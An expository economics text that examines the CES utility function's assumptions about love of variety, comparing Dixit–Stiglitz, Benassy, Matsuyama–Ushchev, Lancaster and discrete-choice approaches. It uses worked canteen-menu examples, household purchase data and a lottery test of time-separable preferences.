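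This happens because two errors cancel out. A new firm counts the sales it takes from existing firms as a gain, although those firms lose them. On its own, this would lead too many firms to enter. But the new firm also can't charge each customer the full value of having another variety, which on its own would lead too few to enter. Thisse and Ushchev show that, among utility functions that add up a separate term for each variety and treat all varieties alike, only the CES makes the errors cancel whatever the costs and the size of the market.

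Dixit and Stiglitz studied a more general economy in which people could also spend on something outside the group, such as leisure. They compared the market with two ideals. In the constrained optimum, a planner chooses prices and the number of firms, but no firm may make a loss. In the unconstrained optimum, the planner can also tax people to pay for set-ups.

With CES preferences, the market has the same price, output per firm and number of firms as the constrained optimum. In the unconstrained optimum, price equals marginal cost and there are more firms, but each firm still produces the same amount. So even an unconstrained planner would not want the longer production runs that critics of excess capacity had recommended.

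The difference between the two ideals can be small. Suppose people have 200 units of time, and their utility is the square root of the product of leisure and the CES utility from lunch. At σ = 5, the market uses 100 units for lunch and supplies 20 varieties. The unconstrained planner uses about 110 and supplies 22, because subsidised dishes lead people to give up some leisure. The gain is worth less than 1% of people's income.

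To simplify, Dixit and Stiglitz assumed that each firm is too small to affect the general level of prices. According to a formula in Alfaro's notes, each of 20 equal firms actually faces an elasticity of 4.8, not 5. Firms would then charge slightly more, and there would be room for 20.8 firms, which in practice still means 20. d'Aspremont and colleagues confirm that the simplification makes the predicted number of firms too low but does little harm when there are many firms.

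The CES assumption matters much more. When Dixit and Stiglitz replaced x^ρ with a general function v(x), the market could have too many firms or too few. A firm's revenue is proportional to x · v′(x), while its contribution to utility is v(x). If the ratio of revenue to contribution rises with output, firms gain more from expanding than society does, and the market ends up with too few firms that are too large. Dixit and Stiglitz thought this case was more likely. But the ratio falls for some ordinary functions, such as 1 − e^(−x), and Thisse and Ushchev show that the market then has too many firms.

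Dixit and Stiglitz also considered products that differ in how intensely people want them. If a few people love opera and many people mildly enjoy football, an opera company may be unable to turn enough of its audience's enjoyment into revenue to cover its costs. The market would then favour football too much, even if the total number of products were about right. Stiglitz later warned economists to take any finding of efficiency from the model "with a grain of salt".

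### An insatiable taste for variety

Lancaster's main objection to the CES function is that it implies "an insatiable taste for variety". At given prices, a consumer is always better off dividing a budget among n varieties than among n − 1, however large n is. He thought that Chamberlin had understated the benefits of variety and that Dixit and Stiglitz had overstated them.

The formula even implies that the consumer will buy some of every new variety at any price, as Alfaro notes, because the marginal utility of a variety is infinite when the consumer has none of it. The amounts can be tiny, so this is less absurd than it sounds. Suppose a canteen with 20 equally priced dishes adds another at twice the price. At σ = 5, a diner buys 1/32 as much of it as of each other dish, and the addition is worth only 0.08% of the budget. At the same price as the others, it would be worth 1.2%.

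The objection is more serious when varieties are cheap to add. A canteen manager choosing between 20 and 22 dishes can use the formula without believing what it implies about 2,000. But if adding a dish costs almost nothing, the formula's best menu is far larger than any that people have experienced, and it comes out best only because of an assumption that nobody has tested at that size.

The CES function also doesn't account for crowding among similar varieties. In a small canteen a third soup may be a real addition, but among 300 soups another one probably resembles one already on the menu. Dixit and Stiglitz acknowledged that real products often lie along a range, with neighbours being closer substitutes, but their function treats every pair as equally different. If a canteen sold its only soup under two names and an economist counted two varieties, utility would appear to rise by 19%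 at σ = 5. Economists can add weights to show that diners like soup more than curry, but each weight applies to a single dish, so weights can't show that two dishes are alike.

Finding something on a long menu also takes effort. Stiglitz and Steven Salop built a model in 1987 in which people have to search for products they like. An extra product makes a good match more likely to exist but can make it harder to find, so more variety can leave people worse off. The CES function assumes that the diner knows the whole menu and orders a little of everything without effort.

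### The defence from tractability

Economists kept using the CES function largely because it made problems solvable. According to Brakman and Heijdra (2003), in *The Monopolistic Competition Revolution in Retrospect*, the profession had rejected Chamberlin's way of modelling his ideas more than the ideas themselves, because it seemed unworkable. With the CES function, a firm needs to know only its own price and a single index of everyone else's. If the varieties have different prices, that index is

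P = (p₁^(1−σ) + p₂^(1−σ) + … + pₙ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

and utility is simply E/P. Adding varieties lowers P even if no individual price changes, so economists can treat a longer menu as a fall in the cost of living.

Paul Krugman defended this kind of modelling in his Nobel lecture, *The Increasing Returns Revolution in Trade and Geography* (2008). He had used the Dixit–Stiglitz model to explain why similar countries sell each other similar goods, as the United States and Canada do with cars. If each model of car has a large set-up cost and buyers want variety, each country can specialise in some models and import the rest. Krugman said there was no good reason to believe that the Dixit–Stiglitz assumptions were "remotely true in reality". He and his colleagues chose them knowingly, to get a solvable example of something that older trade theories had left out.

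Goods can enter utility in the same way without being perfect substitutes, though some early critics told Krugman otherwise. Soup and curry enter √x + √y in the same way, and the diner still prefers to have both. Other critics complained that the assumptions were unrealistic, which is a fair complaint for some purposes. Krugman's explanation depends on buyers valuing foreign varieties but not on exactly how much, whereas a canteen choosing between 20 dishes and 50 needs to know how much its diners value variety.

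The main alternative is to assume that each person has an ideal variety and buys whatever comes closest to it. Neary (2012), in lecture slides titled *Monopolistic Competition*, calls this approach difficult and notes that it agrees with the Dixit–Stiglitz approach about what markets will do, but not about what they ought to do. Matsuyama and Ushchev report that several economists prefer it because the benefit of another variety shrinks as more varieties become available, yet few use it in models of whole economies because it is hard to work with. Tractability is therefore a good reason to use the CES function to predict trade or prices, but not to trust the value it places on variety.

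That value rests on very indirect evidence. An economist can estimate σ by observing how much diners switch from curry to soup when soup becomes cheaper. The CES function then uses that estimate to calculate the value of a longer menu, although the diners may never have seen the number of dishes change. In *Essays on product variety gains from international trade*, Ardelean allowed love of variety to differ from the value implied by σ and estimated it to be 42% lower than in Krugman's model.

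## Setting the value of variety separately and letting it diminish

In the CES function, σ determines how closely dishes substitute for one another, how much a price rise cuts sales, how much a longer menu is worth, and how large the markup is. A firm facing a demand elasticity of σ sets its price above marginal cost by a fraction 1/(σ − 1), which is also the CES measure of love of variety. Benassy (1996), in *Taste for Variety and Optimum Production Patterns in Monopolistic Competition*, objected that such models link the taste for variety to market power in a "close but arbitrary manner".

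The proportional gain from a longer menu also never shrinks, however long the menu already is. Economists have dealt with the two problems in different ways.

### A separate exponent

Benassy's solution was to multiply the CES function by a power of n:

U = n^(q − 1/(σ−1)) · (x₁^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If all dishes cost the same, the CES part comes to n^(1/(σ−1)) · E/p, as before. The multiplier cancels that power of n and leaves

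U = n^q · E/p.

Love of variety now equals q, whatever the value of σ. At q = 0 a longer menu has no added value, and at q = 1/(σ − 1) the multiplier equals 1 and the function reduces to the original CES. Dixit and Stiglitz had explored the idea in a section of a 1975 working paper that treated diversity as a public good. The label fits because n counts the dishes on the menu, and every diner gets the same multiplier whatever they order.

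For the same reason, q doesn't affect what people buy from a fixed menu. The multiplier scales the utility of every available bundle equally, so it can't change which one the diner likes best. Whether q is 0.1 or 1, the diner buys soup and curry in the ratio (p₂/p₁)^σ, so we can't estimate q from the diner's receipts, even with ten years of them.

Changing the menu may not reveal q either. If the lunch budget is fixed, diners divide it among the new dishes as the CES function predicts, and q affects only how well off they are. Gouel and Jean (2021), in *Love of Variety and Gains from Trade*, note that the same is true of a whole economy with one sector and no intermediate goods. To learn q, an economist needs to observe something that depends on the value of the whole menu, such as how much people spend on lunch rather than on other things.

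The canteen manager, though, needs q and can ignore σ. With R units of resources and a set-up cost of a per dish, utility is n^q · (R − an). The calculation used for the CES menu, with q in place of 1/(σ − 1), gives

n = qR/(a(1 + q)) and x = a/q.

With R = 100 and a = 1, the results are as follows.

| q | Best number of dishes | Portions of each | Utility lost by offering 20 dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
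| 0.1 | 9 | about 10 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 4 | none |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 36% |

The diners in all three rows could have σ = 5. Ardelean estimated from trade that love of variety is 42% below the CES value. If the same were true of these diners, q would be 0.145 and the best menu would have 13 dishes.

A market would supply 20 dishes in every row, because firms' prices and sales depend on σ alone. That is about twice the best number at q = 0.1 and far too few at q = 1. So the market supplies the best menu under CES preferences because those preferences set q equal to 1/(σ − 1). Bajo, Bennhoff and Ferrari prove a similar result for an economy whose firms differ in productivity in *Not-So-Cleansing Recessions* (2026).

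Awkwardly, the multiplier lets a new good make people noticeably better or worse off even if they hardly consume it. Suppose the canteen with 20 dishes adds another at twice the price, which was worth 0.08% of the budget under CES preferences with σ = 5. If q is 0.1, the exponent on the multiplier is −0.15, and the new dish makes the diner 0.65% worse off, although they could choose not to order it. If q is 1, the dish makes them 3.8% better off, although they eat very little of it. People may dislike searching a long menu, or enjoy having one, but the formula includes the effect without modelling any reason for it.

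### Recessions and trade

Bajo and colleagues use the separate exponent to examine the old argument that recessions do lasting good because the least productive firms close and better ones replace them. In their model, a recession is a temporary rise in the fixed cost of staying open, which causes the weakest firms to close. New firms learn how productive they are only after paying to enter, so those that survive come from the whole range of viable firms. They are larger on average than the firms that closed, so it takes fewer of them to fill the market, and the economy ends up with better firms but less variety.

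In the simplest version, where total spending is fixed, the lasting change in output is

Δ log Y = (q − 1/(σ − 1)) · Δ log M,

where M is the number of firms. Suppose σ is 5.8 and a recession permanently removes 10% of firms. Higher average productivity adds about 2% to output. If q is 0.5, the loss of variety takes away about 5%, and output ends up 3% lower. If q is 0.1, output ends up 1% higher. With the ordinary CES function, the two effects cancel exactly, so an economist who used it would have assumed the answer before looking at any data.

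When Bajo and colleagues let wages and incomes adjust, recessions look a little better, because fewer firms need less labour for overheads. The value of q at which a recession does no lasting harm is then somewhat above 1/(σ − 1). Their estimates of q, between 0.51 and 0.63, exceed the CES value in 54 of 56 industries. The estimates are for inputs that firms buy, so they are a poor guide to how much diners value a longer menu.

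The separate exponent reveals a hidden difference between trade models. Economists often compare these models by giving them the same trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade responds to its costs. In Krugman's model, this elasticity also fixes love of variety. In a later model by Marc Melitz, where firms differ in productivity, the same elasticity implies a stronger love of variety. When Melitz's model predicts larger gains from trade, the reason might be that trade shifts business to more productive firms, or only that consumers in his model care more about variety.

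Gouel and Jean set love of variety separately so that they could hold it equal across models. In their simulations, the estimated gains from trade commonly varied threefold with the value they chose. They also needed the number of varieties each country sold in each industry, which the usual CES calculation doesn't require. Usable counts rarely exist, so they relied on educated assumptions.

### Closer substitutes on a crowded menu

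With a constant q, every doubling of the menu still raises utility by the same percentage. An economist could replace n^q with a function that levels off, but could not learn its shape from diners' choices from a fixed menu. Matsuyama and Ushchev instead look for diminishing love of variety in demand itself. If dishes become closer substitutes as the menu grows, each added dish should matter less.

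They study preferences that treat all varieties alike and under which a diner with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. Two measures then depend only on the number of varieties:

- **Substitutability, S(n)**, is the price elasticity of demand for one variety when all n have the same price. It also equals the elasticity of substitution between any two of them.
- **Love of variety, L(n)**, is the percentage fall in the cost of a unit of utility when n rises by 1% and prices stay the same. In symbols, L(n) = −d ln P/d ln n.

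Under CES preferences, S(n) = σ and L(n) = 1/(σ − 1). In general the two measures need not be related in any simple way, and Matsuyama and Ushchev write that "almost anything goes". They therefore turn to narrower classes of preferences.

In three of these classes, a variety's price elasticity depends only on its price relative to a single index of all prices. The classes are called homothetic single aggregator (H.S.A.), homothetic direct implicit additivity and homothetic indirect implicit additivity, and they overlap only at CES. Much depends on whether demand also obeys Marshall's second law, under which the price elasticity of demand for a good rises with its price. A 10% price rise then drives away a larger share of customers from an expensive dish than from a cheap one.

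Matsuyama and Ushchev prove that in these three classes

S′(n) > 0 if and only if the second law holds.

Adding a dish to the menu lowers the price index, so each existing dish becomes relatively more expensive even though its own price has not changed. The existing dish's elasticity changes as it would if the canteen had raised its price.

They also prove that if S keeps rising from some menu size onwards, L keeps falling from there, and that

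L′(n) < 0 if and only if L(n) < 1/(S(n) − 1).

So the CES formula overstates love of variety exactly when love of variety is diminishing.

The demand curve for a single dish shows why. What the dish is worth to diners, beyond what they pay, depends on how many portions they would still buy at higher prices. In the H.S.A. class, this gives

L(n) = 1/(S̄(n) − 1),

where S̄(n) is the average elasticity over all prices above the present one, weighted by sales at each price. The CES formula uses the elasticity at the present price instead. If demand becomes more elastic as the price rises, sales fall away faster than the formula assumes, and the dish is worth less. Similar averages work for the other two classes.

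A longer menu raises each dish's relative price, so the average S̄ no longer includes the elasticities just above the old price. If those were below average, S̄ rises and L falls. This happens exactly when S(n) is less than S̄(n), which is also when the CES formula gives too high a value. The average can rise even where the elasticity dips for a while, so love of variety can diminish without S rising everywhere. Within these classes, L is constant only under CES preferences.

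### A worked example with translog demand

The translog system belongs to the H.S.A. class and obeys the second law. Dish i receives a share of the budget equal to

1/n − γ · (ln pᵢ − the average of ln p),

where γ measures how strongly the share responds to price. Suppose γ is 0.2 and there are 20 equally priced dishes, each with 5% of the budget. If soup becomes 10% more expensive, its share falls to 3.2%. At 20% it is down to 1.5%, and at about 30% soup stops selling.

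For translog demand, Matsuyama and Ushchev's measures are

S(n) = 1 + γn and L(n) = 1/(2γn).

With 20 dishes, the elasticity S is 5. An economist who observed that elasticity and assumed CES preferences would calculate love of variety as 0.25, but it is 0.125. The CES figure is twice the true one at every menu size. Another of the paper's theorems shows that the gap between the two figures tends to zero as n grows, but in this example that happens only because both figures tend to zero.

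Adding up the gains from each small increase in n gives utility proportional to e^(−1/(2γn)) times the number of portions. Doubling the menu from 20 dishes to 40 raises utility by 6%, and doubling it again adds 3%. Expanding the menu from 20 dishes to an unlimited number would raise utility by only 13%. In these three classes, the total gain has a limit if and only if a variety stops selling at some price.

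The canteen's best menu now changes much less when set-up costs fall. The table keeps R at 100 and compares the best menu for this diner with the one a CES manager would choose after observing an elasticity of 5.

| Set-up cost | Best menu under translog | Menu chosen using CES | Utility the diner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 49 | 200 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 157 | 2,000 | 18% |

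Using the wrong formula hardly matters when each dish takes a lot of resources to set up. But when set-ups take few resources, a manager who uses the CES formula still devotes a fifth of all resources to them, for variety that adds almost nothing.

The translog system is less believable for short menus. With γ = 0.2, going from one dish to two would multiply utility by 3.5, compared with a 19% gain under CES preferences with σ = 5. The theory assumes that each dish is a tiny part of the menu, so the formula can be sensible for the fortieth dish but shouldn't be relied on for the second.

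### When the CES formula understates the gain

Love of variety can also be larger than the CES formula implies. Suppose a diner spends half the food budget on everyday lunches, where almost any dish will do and σ is 8, and half on dinners with friends, where σ is 2. The same dishes are available for both. When all prices are equal, the overall elasticity is the average of 8 and 2, or 5. Love of variety is the average of 1/7 and 1, or 0.57, more than twice the 0.25 that the CES formula gives for an elasticity of 5.

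Matsuyama and Ushchev call such preferences geometric means of CES. With E for the average over the different uses,

S = E[σ] and L = E[1/(σ − 1)] ≥ 1/(S − 1),

with equality only if σ is the same in every use. The curve 1/(σ − 1) is steep at low values of σ, so the use with few good substitutes raises the average a great deal. If the two elasticities were 1.1 and 8.9, S would still be 5 but L would be about 5. A second version, which averages the utility functions instead of the price indices, has a different formula for S but the same inequality.

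Both measures stay constant as the menu grows, so an elasticity that doesn't change with n doesn't prove that preferences are CES. A change in one dish's price is more informative. As the dish gets more expensive, people first stop choosing it for lunch, so more of the remaining demand comes from dinners, where people are less sensitive to price. The elasticity therefore falls as the price rises, contrary to the second law of demand.

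In the next table, every diner has a price elasticity of 5 when there are 20 equally priced dishes. The generalised translog becomes more like CES as its extra parameter, η, grows. The table uses η = 4.

| Preferences | L at 20 dishes | Gain from 20 to 40 | Gain from 40 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translog | 0.125 | 6% | 3% |
| Generalised translog | 0.2 | 14% | 11% |
| CES | 0.25 | 19% | 19% |
| Lunches and dinners | 0.57 | 49% | 49% |

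### Choosing between them

The separate exponent is easy to use and leaves CES demand unchanged. It suits a manager who has direct evidence of what a longer menu is worth, or who wants to see how much a decision depends on that value. Letting substitutability rise with n explains why the gain diminishes, and purchase data can partly show this because the second law is testable. But the value this approach assigns to a dish depends on demand at prices up to the point where sales stop, and few sellers ever charge that much.

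Economists can also combine the two by putting a multiplier in front of any of these demand systems. Matsuyama and Ushchev call the multiplier's contribution to love of variety the Benassy residual, and its size depends on the demand system. If someone measured love of variety directly at 0.5 in the 20-dish canteen, the multiplier would contribute 0.25 under CES preferences and 0.375 under translog preferences. It would contribute nothing with the lunches and dinners, which already imply slightly more than 0.5.

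Such a combination may be needed to fit the existing evidence. Bajo and colleagues cite recent support for the second law, which by itself makes love of variety smaller than the CES formula implies, but their own estimates are well above the CES value. Both findings could be right if variety also has a benefit that doesn't affect which products people buy. Their general model allows for this, but they estimated the version with a constant q because the general one was too hard to work with. That version can indicate whether an industry would gain from slightly more variety, but not when the gains run out.

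## Checking whether one person or a population wants the variety

Dixit and Stiglitz left open whether their model describes one person who likes a mix of goods or a population of people who each prefer different goods. A firm can ignore the difference if it only wants to predict its sales, but it matters to a planner who uses the formula to decide what each person gets.

### One ideal dish each

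Some models start from people who don't want to mix varieties. In 1929 Harold Hotelling imagined shops along a main street, with customers living at regular intervals between them. Each customer wants a fixed amount of the same good and buys it wherever the price plus the cost of the journey is lowest. Lancaster later replaced the street with a range of product designs. Each person has an ideal variety and buys whichever available one offers the best combination of price and closeness to that ideal. A compensating function, h(x), gives the number of units of a variety at distance x from the ideal that would please the person as much as one unit of the ideal.

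Suppose curries range in heat from 0 to 10 and diners' ideals lie evenly across that range. Suppose also that a diner needs h(x) = 1 + x²/25 portions of a curry x points from their ideal to be as content as with one ideal portion. The average diner then needs 1.33 portions if there is one medium curry, 1.08 if there are two well-placed curries, and 1.01 if there are five. Going from 20 curries to 40 saves the average diner less than a thousandth of a portion, whereas under the CES function with σ = 5 the same change is worth 19% of the budget. Diners differ in more than how hot they like their food, so real gains would run out more slowly, but they would still run out because nobody can do better than their ideal dish.

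Market size is also a poorer guide to the right range of products in these models. Lancaster points out that a larger market can have less variety than a smaller one if its customers' tastes are more alike.

Competition works differently too. A new medium-hot curry takes customers from the next milder and next hotter curries, while a new dish in the CES model takes them evenly from the whole menu. This difference can disappear when products vary in enough respects. Three points can all be equally far apart on a map but not along a street, and with enough dimensions any number of products can be equally far apart.

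### How single-dish diners add up to a CES function

*The CES is a discrete choice model?* (Anderson, de Palma and Thisse, 1987) connected the two approaches by showing that a population can produce CES demand even if each person buys only one variety. The derivation has four steps.

1. Diner i values a portion of dish j at vᵢⱼ, and their utility is the sum of vᵢⱼ · xⱼ over all the dishes. The dishes are perfect substitutes for this diner, who therefore spends the whole budget on the one with the highest vᵢⱼ/pⱼ.
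2. Tastes vary between diners, and a diner's liking for one dish says nothing about their liking for another. The proportion of diners who value any given dish at less than z is e^(−z^(−(σ−1))).
3. The share of diners who choose dish j is then pⱼ^(1−σ) divided by the sum of p^(1−σ) over all dishes. Economists call this way of dividing people among options a logit model.
4. A diner with budget y who chooses dish j gets y/pⱼ portions. If budgets are unrelated to tastes, soup and curry sell in the ratio (p₂/p₁)^σ, exactly as under the CES function.

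Suppose 1,000 diners each spend 1 on lunch, with σ = 5. When soup and curry both cost 1, each dish has 500 customers. If the price of soup falls to 0.9, soup's share becomes 1/(1 + 0.9⁴), or 60.4%, as about 104 people switch from curry. The 604 soup customers get 671 portions between them, and the other 396 diners have a portion of curry each. The canteen sells 69% more soup than curry, the same figure as for a single CES diner, even though none of the 1,000 diners eats both.

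The elasticity now describes how strongly people prefer their favourites. At σ = 5, half the diners in this canteen value their favourite at least 32% more than the other dish. At σ = 2, half value it at least three times as much. Diners with the lower elasticity care more about getting one particular dish, so a manager would be wrong to take it as a sign that they like mixing.

The value of a longer menu also has a new explanation. With more dishes to choose from, a diner's favourite is likely to be better. Under the distribution in step 2, the median value of a favourite rises in proportion to n^(1/(σ−1)), which is the CES love of variety again. Extra dishes never stop adding value, because the distribution has no upper limit. However many dishes the canteen already serves, a few people may love the next one far more than anything they have tried.

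Conley and Driskill (2011), by contrast, argue that the benefits of extra diversity shrink to zero as the economy grows, because each person uses only a limited number of products. That limit can't be enough by itself, since the diners above eat one dish each and still gain 19% from every doubling of the menu. There also has to be a limit on how good a match can get, as there is for Lancaster's diners.

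A similar equivalence holds when everyone buys a fixed quantity. *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model* (Anderson, de Palma and Thisse, 1988) showed that logit demand can also be derived by maximising a utility function containing entropy, a measure of how evenly purchases are spread across products. So a utility function that seems to reward evenness for its own sake may only describe the combined purchases of people who each chose one product.

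### Beyond the CES function

Step 2 uses a very specific distribution of tastes. It implies, for example, that a diner who loves lentil soup is no more likely than anyone else to enjoy tomato soup. Dubé, Joo and Kim (2022), in *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, extended the result to a much wider range of populations, including ones where people who like one soup tend to like others.

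Write the logarithm of a diner's value for dish j as θⱼ + εⱼ, where θⱼ is the dish's general appeal and εⱼ varies between diners. Dubé and colleagues allow almost any smooth joint distribution for the ε terms. They then define

G = E[max(θⱼ − ln pⱼ + εⱼ)],

where the maximum is over dishes and E is the average over diners' tastes. The total demand of a population with combined budget Y is the same as that of one consumer whose utility, at given prices, is Y · e^G. For the CES population, e^G is proportional to 1/P, which gives the familiar E/P with Y as the budget.

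The result holds only if diners treat the dishes as perfect substitutes and can buy any fraction of a portion. If they can buy only whole portions, the usual model can have a diner buy a lunch that exceeds their budget and spend a negative amount on everything else. The published version, *Discrete/continuous choice models and representative consumer theory* (2025), adds that the equivalence generally fails if people's choice of product depends on the size of their budget.

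Dubé and colleagues also cite evidence that American shoppers pick a single brand in a category in over 90% of transactions. That supports the one-product assumption for a shopping trip, but a diner who alternates between soup and curry also buys one dish at a time. The derivation works whether diners keep the same tastes for life or have new ones every day. If prices are steady, diners with lasting tastes eat the same lunch every day and diners with changing tastes vary theirs, but the canteen expects to sell the same amount of each dish in both cases.

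Total demand can sometimes prove that people are mixing. If a rise in the price of soup makes diners spend a smaller share of their budgets on curry, some of them must be combining the two, because single-dish buyers with fixed budgets would either switch to curry or not change dishes. The evidence is weaker when the dishes are substitutes, as varieties usually are. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) prove in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* that for two substitutes, single-dish buyers can reproduce any demand whose proportions don't change with the budget. With three or more products, they can reproduce much of this demand, but not all.

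### The same sales with different welfare

Suppose half a canteen's diners eat only soup and half eat only curry, whatever the prices, and both groups have the same total budget. Spending then always divides equally between the dishes. A single consumer who spent this way would have the utility function √(xy), where x and y are the quantities of soup and curry. That function makes soup worthless without curry, even though no actual diner needs both.

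Sandomirskiy and Ushchev use a similar population to show how misleading a representative consumer can be. People have a combined budget of 3 and always spend 1 on the first good and 2 on the second. The price of the first good then rises from 1 to 32, and the price of the second falls from 64 to 32. They measure the effect on each person by equivalent variation, the change in income at the old prices that would be as good or bad for that person as the new prices.

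If everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget one-third to two-thirds, the population loses 1.5, or half its budget. If one person with a budget of 1 wants only the first good and another with a budget of 2 wants only the second, the population gains about 1.03. The paper prints this gain as 63/32, but its own formula gives 33/32. Total demand is the same in both cases at every price. The total gain is not reassuring, though, because the first person can now buy only a thirty-second of what they could before.

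Those price changes are very large. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that if no price moves by more than 10%, the range of possible answers is at most about 0.5% of the total budget. This result doesn't cover adding varieties, because an unavailable dish is like one with an infinite price.

When the menu doubles at σ = 5, diners who all have CES preferences each gain the equivalent of 19% more budget. If each diner instead eats only a favourite dish and all dishes cost the same, half gain nothing because they still prefer an old dish. The median gain among the other half is 32%. The average over all diners is 24%, so the representative consumer's 19% is too low. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that using a representative consumer always understates this measure, called equivalent variation. It overstates compensating variation, which is how much money people could give up after the change and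 be as well off as before. That figure is 16% for the representative consumer and averages 13% for the single-dish diners.

Dubé and colleagues nevertheless say that their representative consumer is always a valid guide to the population's welfare. Both results can be right because they measure different things. Dubé and colleagues give every consumer the same utility function, which averages the logarithm of what a person would get across all the tastes they might turn out to have. Averaging the single-dish diners' gains in this way gives exactly 19%. This method makes sense if each diner's tastes are drawn afresh every day and the gains even out, but it is much less convincing if the same half of the diners gain nothing every day.

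### What households actually buy

To find out which kind of population exists, an economist needs records of who bought what. *The Rise of Niche Consumption* (Neiman and Vavra, 2019) uses almost 700 million transactions by roughly 170,000 American households between 2004 and 2016. The transactions are for groceries and other household goods, divided into 118 groups such as coffee and cosmetics.

Neiman and Vavra measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of spending. A household that buys only one kind of coffee scores 1, and one that divides its spending equally among four kinds scores 0.25. They calculated the index for each household's yearly spending in each product group and averaged the results, then calculated it again for all households' spending combined.

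Individual households concentrated their spending on fewer favourites, while total spending spread over more products. Household concentration rose in three-quarters of the product groups, and total concentration fell in 80% of them. The ratio of household to total concentration rose in over 90%, with some of the fastest growth in coffee and disposable diapers, but fell for eggs and milk. The general pattern also appeared within income, age and education groups, so growing differences between rich and poor households don't fully explain it.

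Neither simple model can produce this. If every household behaves like the representative consumer, household and total concentration are always equal. If every household buys a single product, household concentration is always 1. If tastes changed between shopping trips, a household's purchases could vary over the year, but if all households drew their tastes from the same distribution, each household's purchases would come to resemble the total.

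Neiman and Vavra's own model combines the two approaches. Households rank products differently, and each has CES preferences but loses a fixed amount of utility for each product it uses, so it buys only its favourites. The model fits the data only if the number of available products grows by about 4.5% a year. Neiman and Vavra estimate that this growth is worth 0.56% a year of spending in these categories. They attribute 93% of the benefit to households finding products that suit them better, and only a small part to each household having more variety.

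In the model, growth in the number of products alone would have slightly reduced household concentration, so something else must have made households narrow their choices, and the data can't fully identify what. The size of the benefit also depends on the assumed distribution of tastes. In household data, two people who each drink only their own favourite coffee look like one household that enjoys variety.

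*The saturation of spending diversity*, a British study, found that the diversity of a household's spending tends to fall when income is high. It attributes this to better-off households concentrating on different things once they have covered the necessities.

### Testing an objective

The canteen's ten regulars buy fifty soups and fifty curries in ten days. Their purchases illustrate the need to check whether one person or the population wants variety before using a formula as an objective. The table gives the Herfindahl index of portion shares at three levels.

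| What the regulars eat | Each lunch | Each diner over ten days | Whole canteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a portion of each dish every day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soup and curry on alternate days | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five always eat soup, five always eat curry | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An objective that uses only the canteen's totals gives all three rows the same score. With a more complicated objective, a manager can check whether only the totals matter by taking a record of who ate what, swapping portions between diners without changing the totals, and recalculating the score. If no swap changes the score, the objective can be fully satisfied even when each diner always eats the same dish, as long as different diners eat different dishes.

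That outcome is good if the diners in the last row have lasting favourites, but bad if they are tired of eating the same thing. Purchase records alone may not show which is true, since a lasting favourite and a habit can produce the same purchases. A bonus for variety in each diner's lunches would not solve this, because it would push contented soup eaters towards curry. The objective has to score each diner's lunches by that diner's own tastes before adding up the results.

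## Deciding whether a sequence can be valued period by period

The simplest way to score one diner's week is to score each lunch by itself and add up the results. This works if the diner's preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value of consumption in one period doesn't depend on consumption in other periods. Most economic models of choice over time assume this.

The standard formula is discounted utility, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. If a diner eats x₀ today, x₁ tomorrow and so on until day T, the sequence is worth

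V = u(x₀) + δ·u(x₁) + δ²·u(x₂) + … + δ^T·u(x_T),

where u is the utility of a day's lunch and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later days less weight. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, according to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. But the formula was simple, and it gained authority when Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from a few plausible-looking postulates, one of which ruled out any interaction between periods.

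### The independence condition

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repair some technical gaps in the derivation and set out its two main conditions:

- **Stationarity.** If two plans start with the same lunch, the diner ranks them as if that lunch were removed and everything else came a day earlier.
- **Initial-tradeoff independence.** If two plans differ only in the first two days, the diner's ranking of them does not depend on what the later lunches are.

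Together these imply that each day's choice doesn't depend on any other day. In Puig's example, a person choosing between an Italian and a Japanese restaurant tonight can't take into account that they ate Japanese food last night or expect to eat it tomorrow. Koopmans admitted that one "cannot claim a high degree of realism" for the condition. Samuelson agreed that yesterday's wine would affect today's choice between wine and milk.

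If a diner eats one dish a day, the discounted sum of utilities is highest when every dish is the favourite. Suppose soup (A) has a utility of 10 and curry (B) has a utility of 8. Soup makes every term in the sum larger, so the best four-day plan is AAAA. A different discount factor changes how much each day counts, but not which dish is best on that day. If the canteen allows only two portions of each dish, the sum is highest for AABB, because an impatient diner gives earlier days more weight.

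Variety on a single plate can still raise the sum. If the diner can mix dishes and u is strictly concave in the quantities, the best plan may be the same half-and-half plate every day.

Alternation alone doesn't prove that preferences are non-separable. A diner might have soup on cold days and curry on warm ones, and a sum of utilities, with a different function for each date, would describe this. A good test has to rule out such explanations.

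### A test with two lotteries

The diner chooses between two tickets, each covering lunch today and tomorrow. The "same" ticket gives an even chance of AA or BB. The "mixed" ticket gives an even chance of AB or BA. Both tickets give a 50% chance of soup on each day.

Write u₁ and u₂ for utility on the two days, including any discounting. The expected sums are

same: ½[u₁(A) + u₂(A)] + ½[u₁(B) + u₂(B)]

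mixed: ½[u₁(A) + u₂(B)] + ½[u₁(B) + u₂(A)].

These contain the same four terms, so a diner who maximises an expected sum must be indifferent between the tickets, whatever the weather or the discount factor. A diner who strictly prefers either ticket is therefore not maximising an expected sum.

Suppose instead that a dish loses 3 units of utility if the diner also had it the day before. Then AA is worth 17 and BB is worth 13, so the same-dish ticket has an expected value of 15, while the mixed ticket is worth 18. The test can also detect boredom too weak to change what the diner orders. If curry had a utility of only 4, the diner would choose AA over AB, but would still value the mixed ticket at 14 and the same-dish ticket at 11.

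Economists call a preference for the mixed ticket intertemporal correlation aversion, because the person dislikes a gamble in which both dates turn out well or both turn out badly. Boredom is only one possible cause. Without boredom, AA gives a total of 20 and BB gives 16, while the mixed ticket gives 18 for certain. A cautious diner might prefer the certain 18, yet choose soup every day if free to choose.

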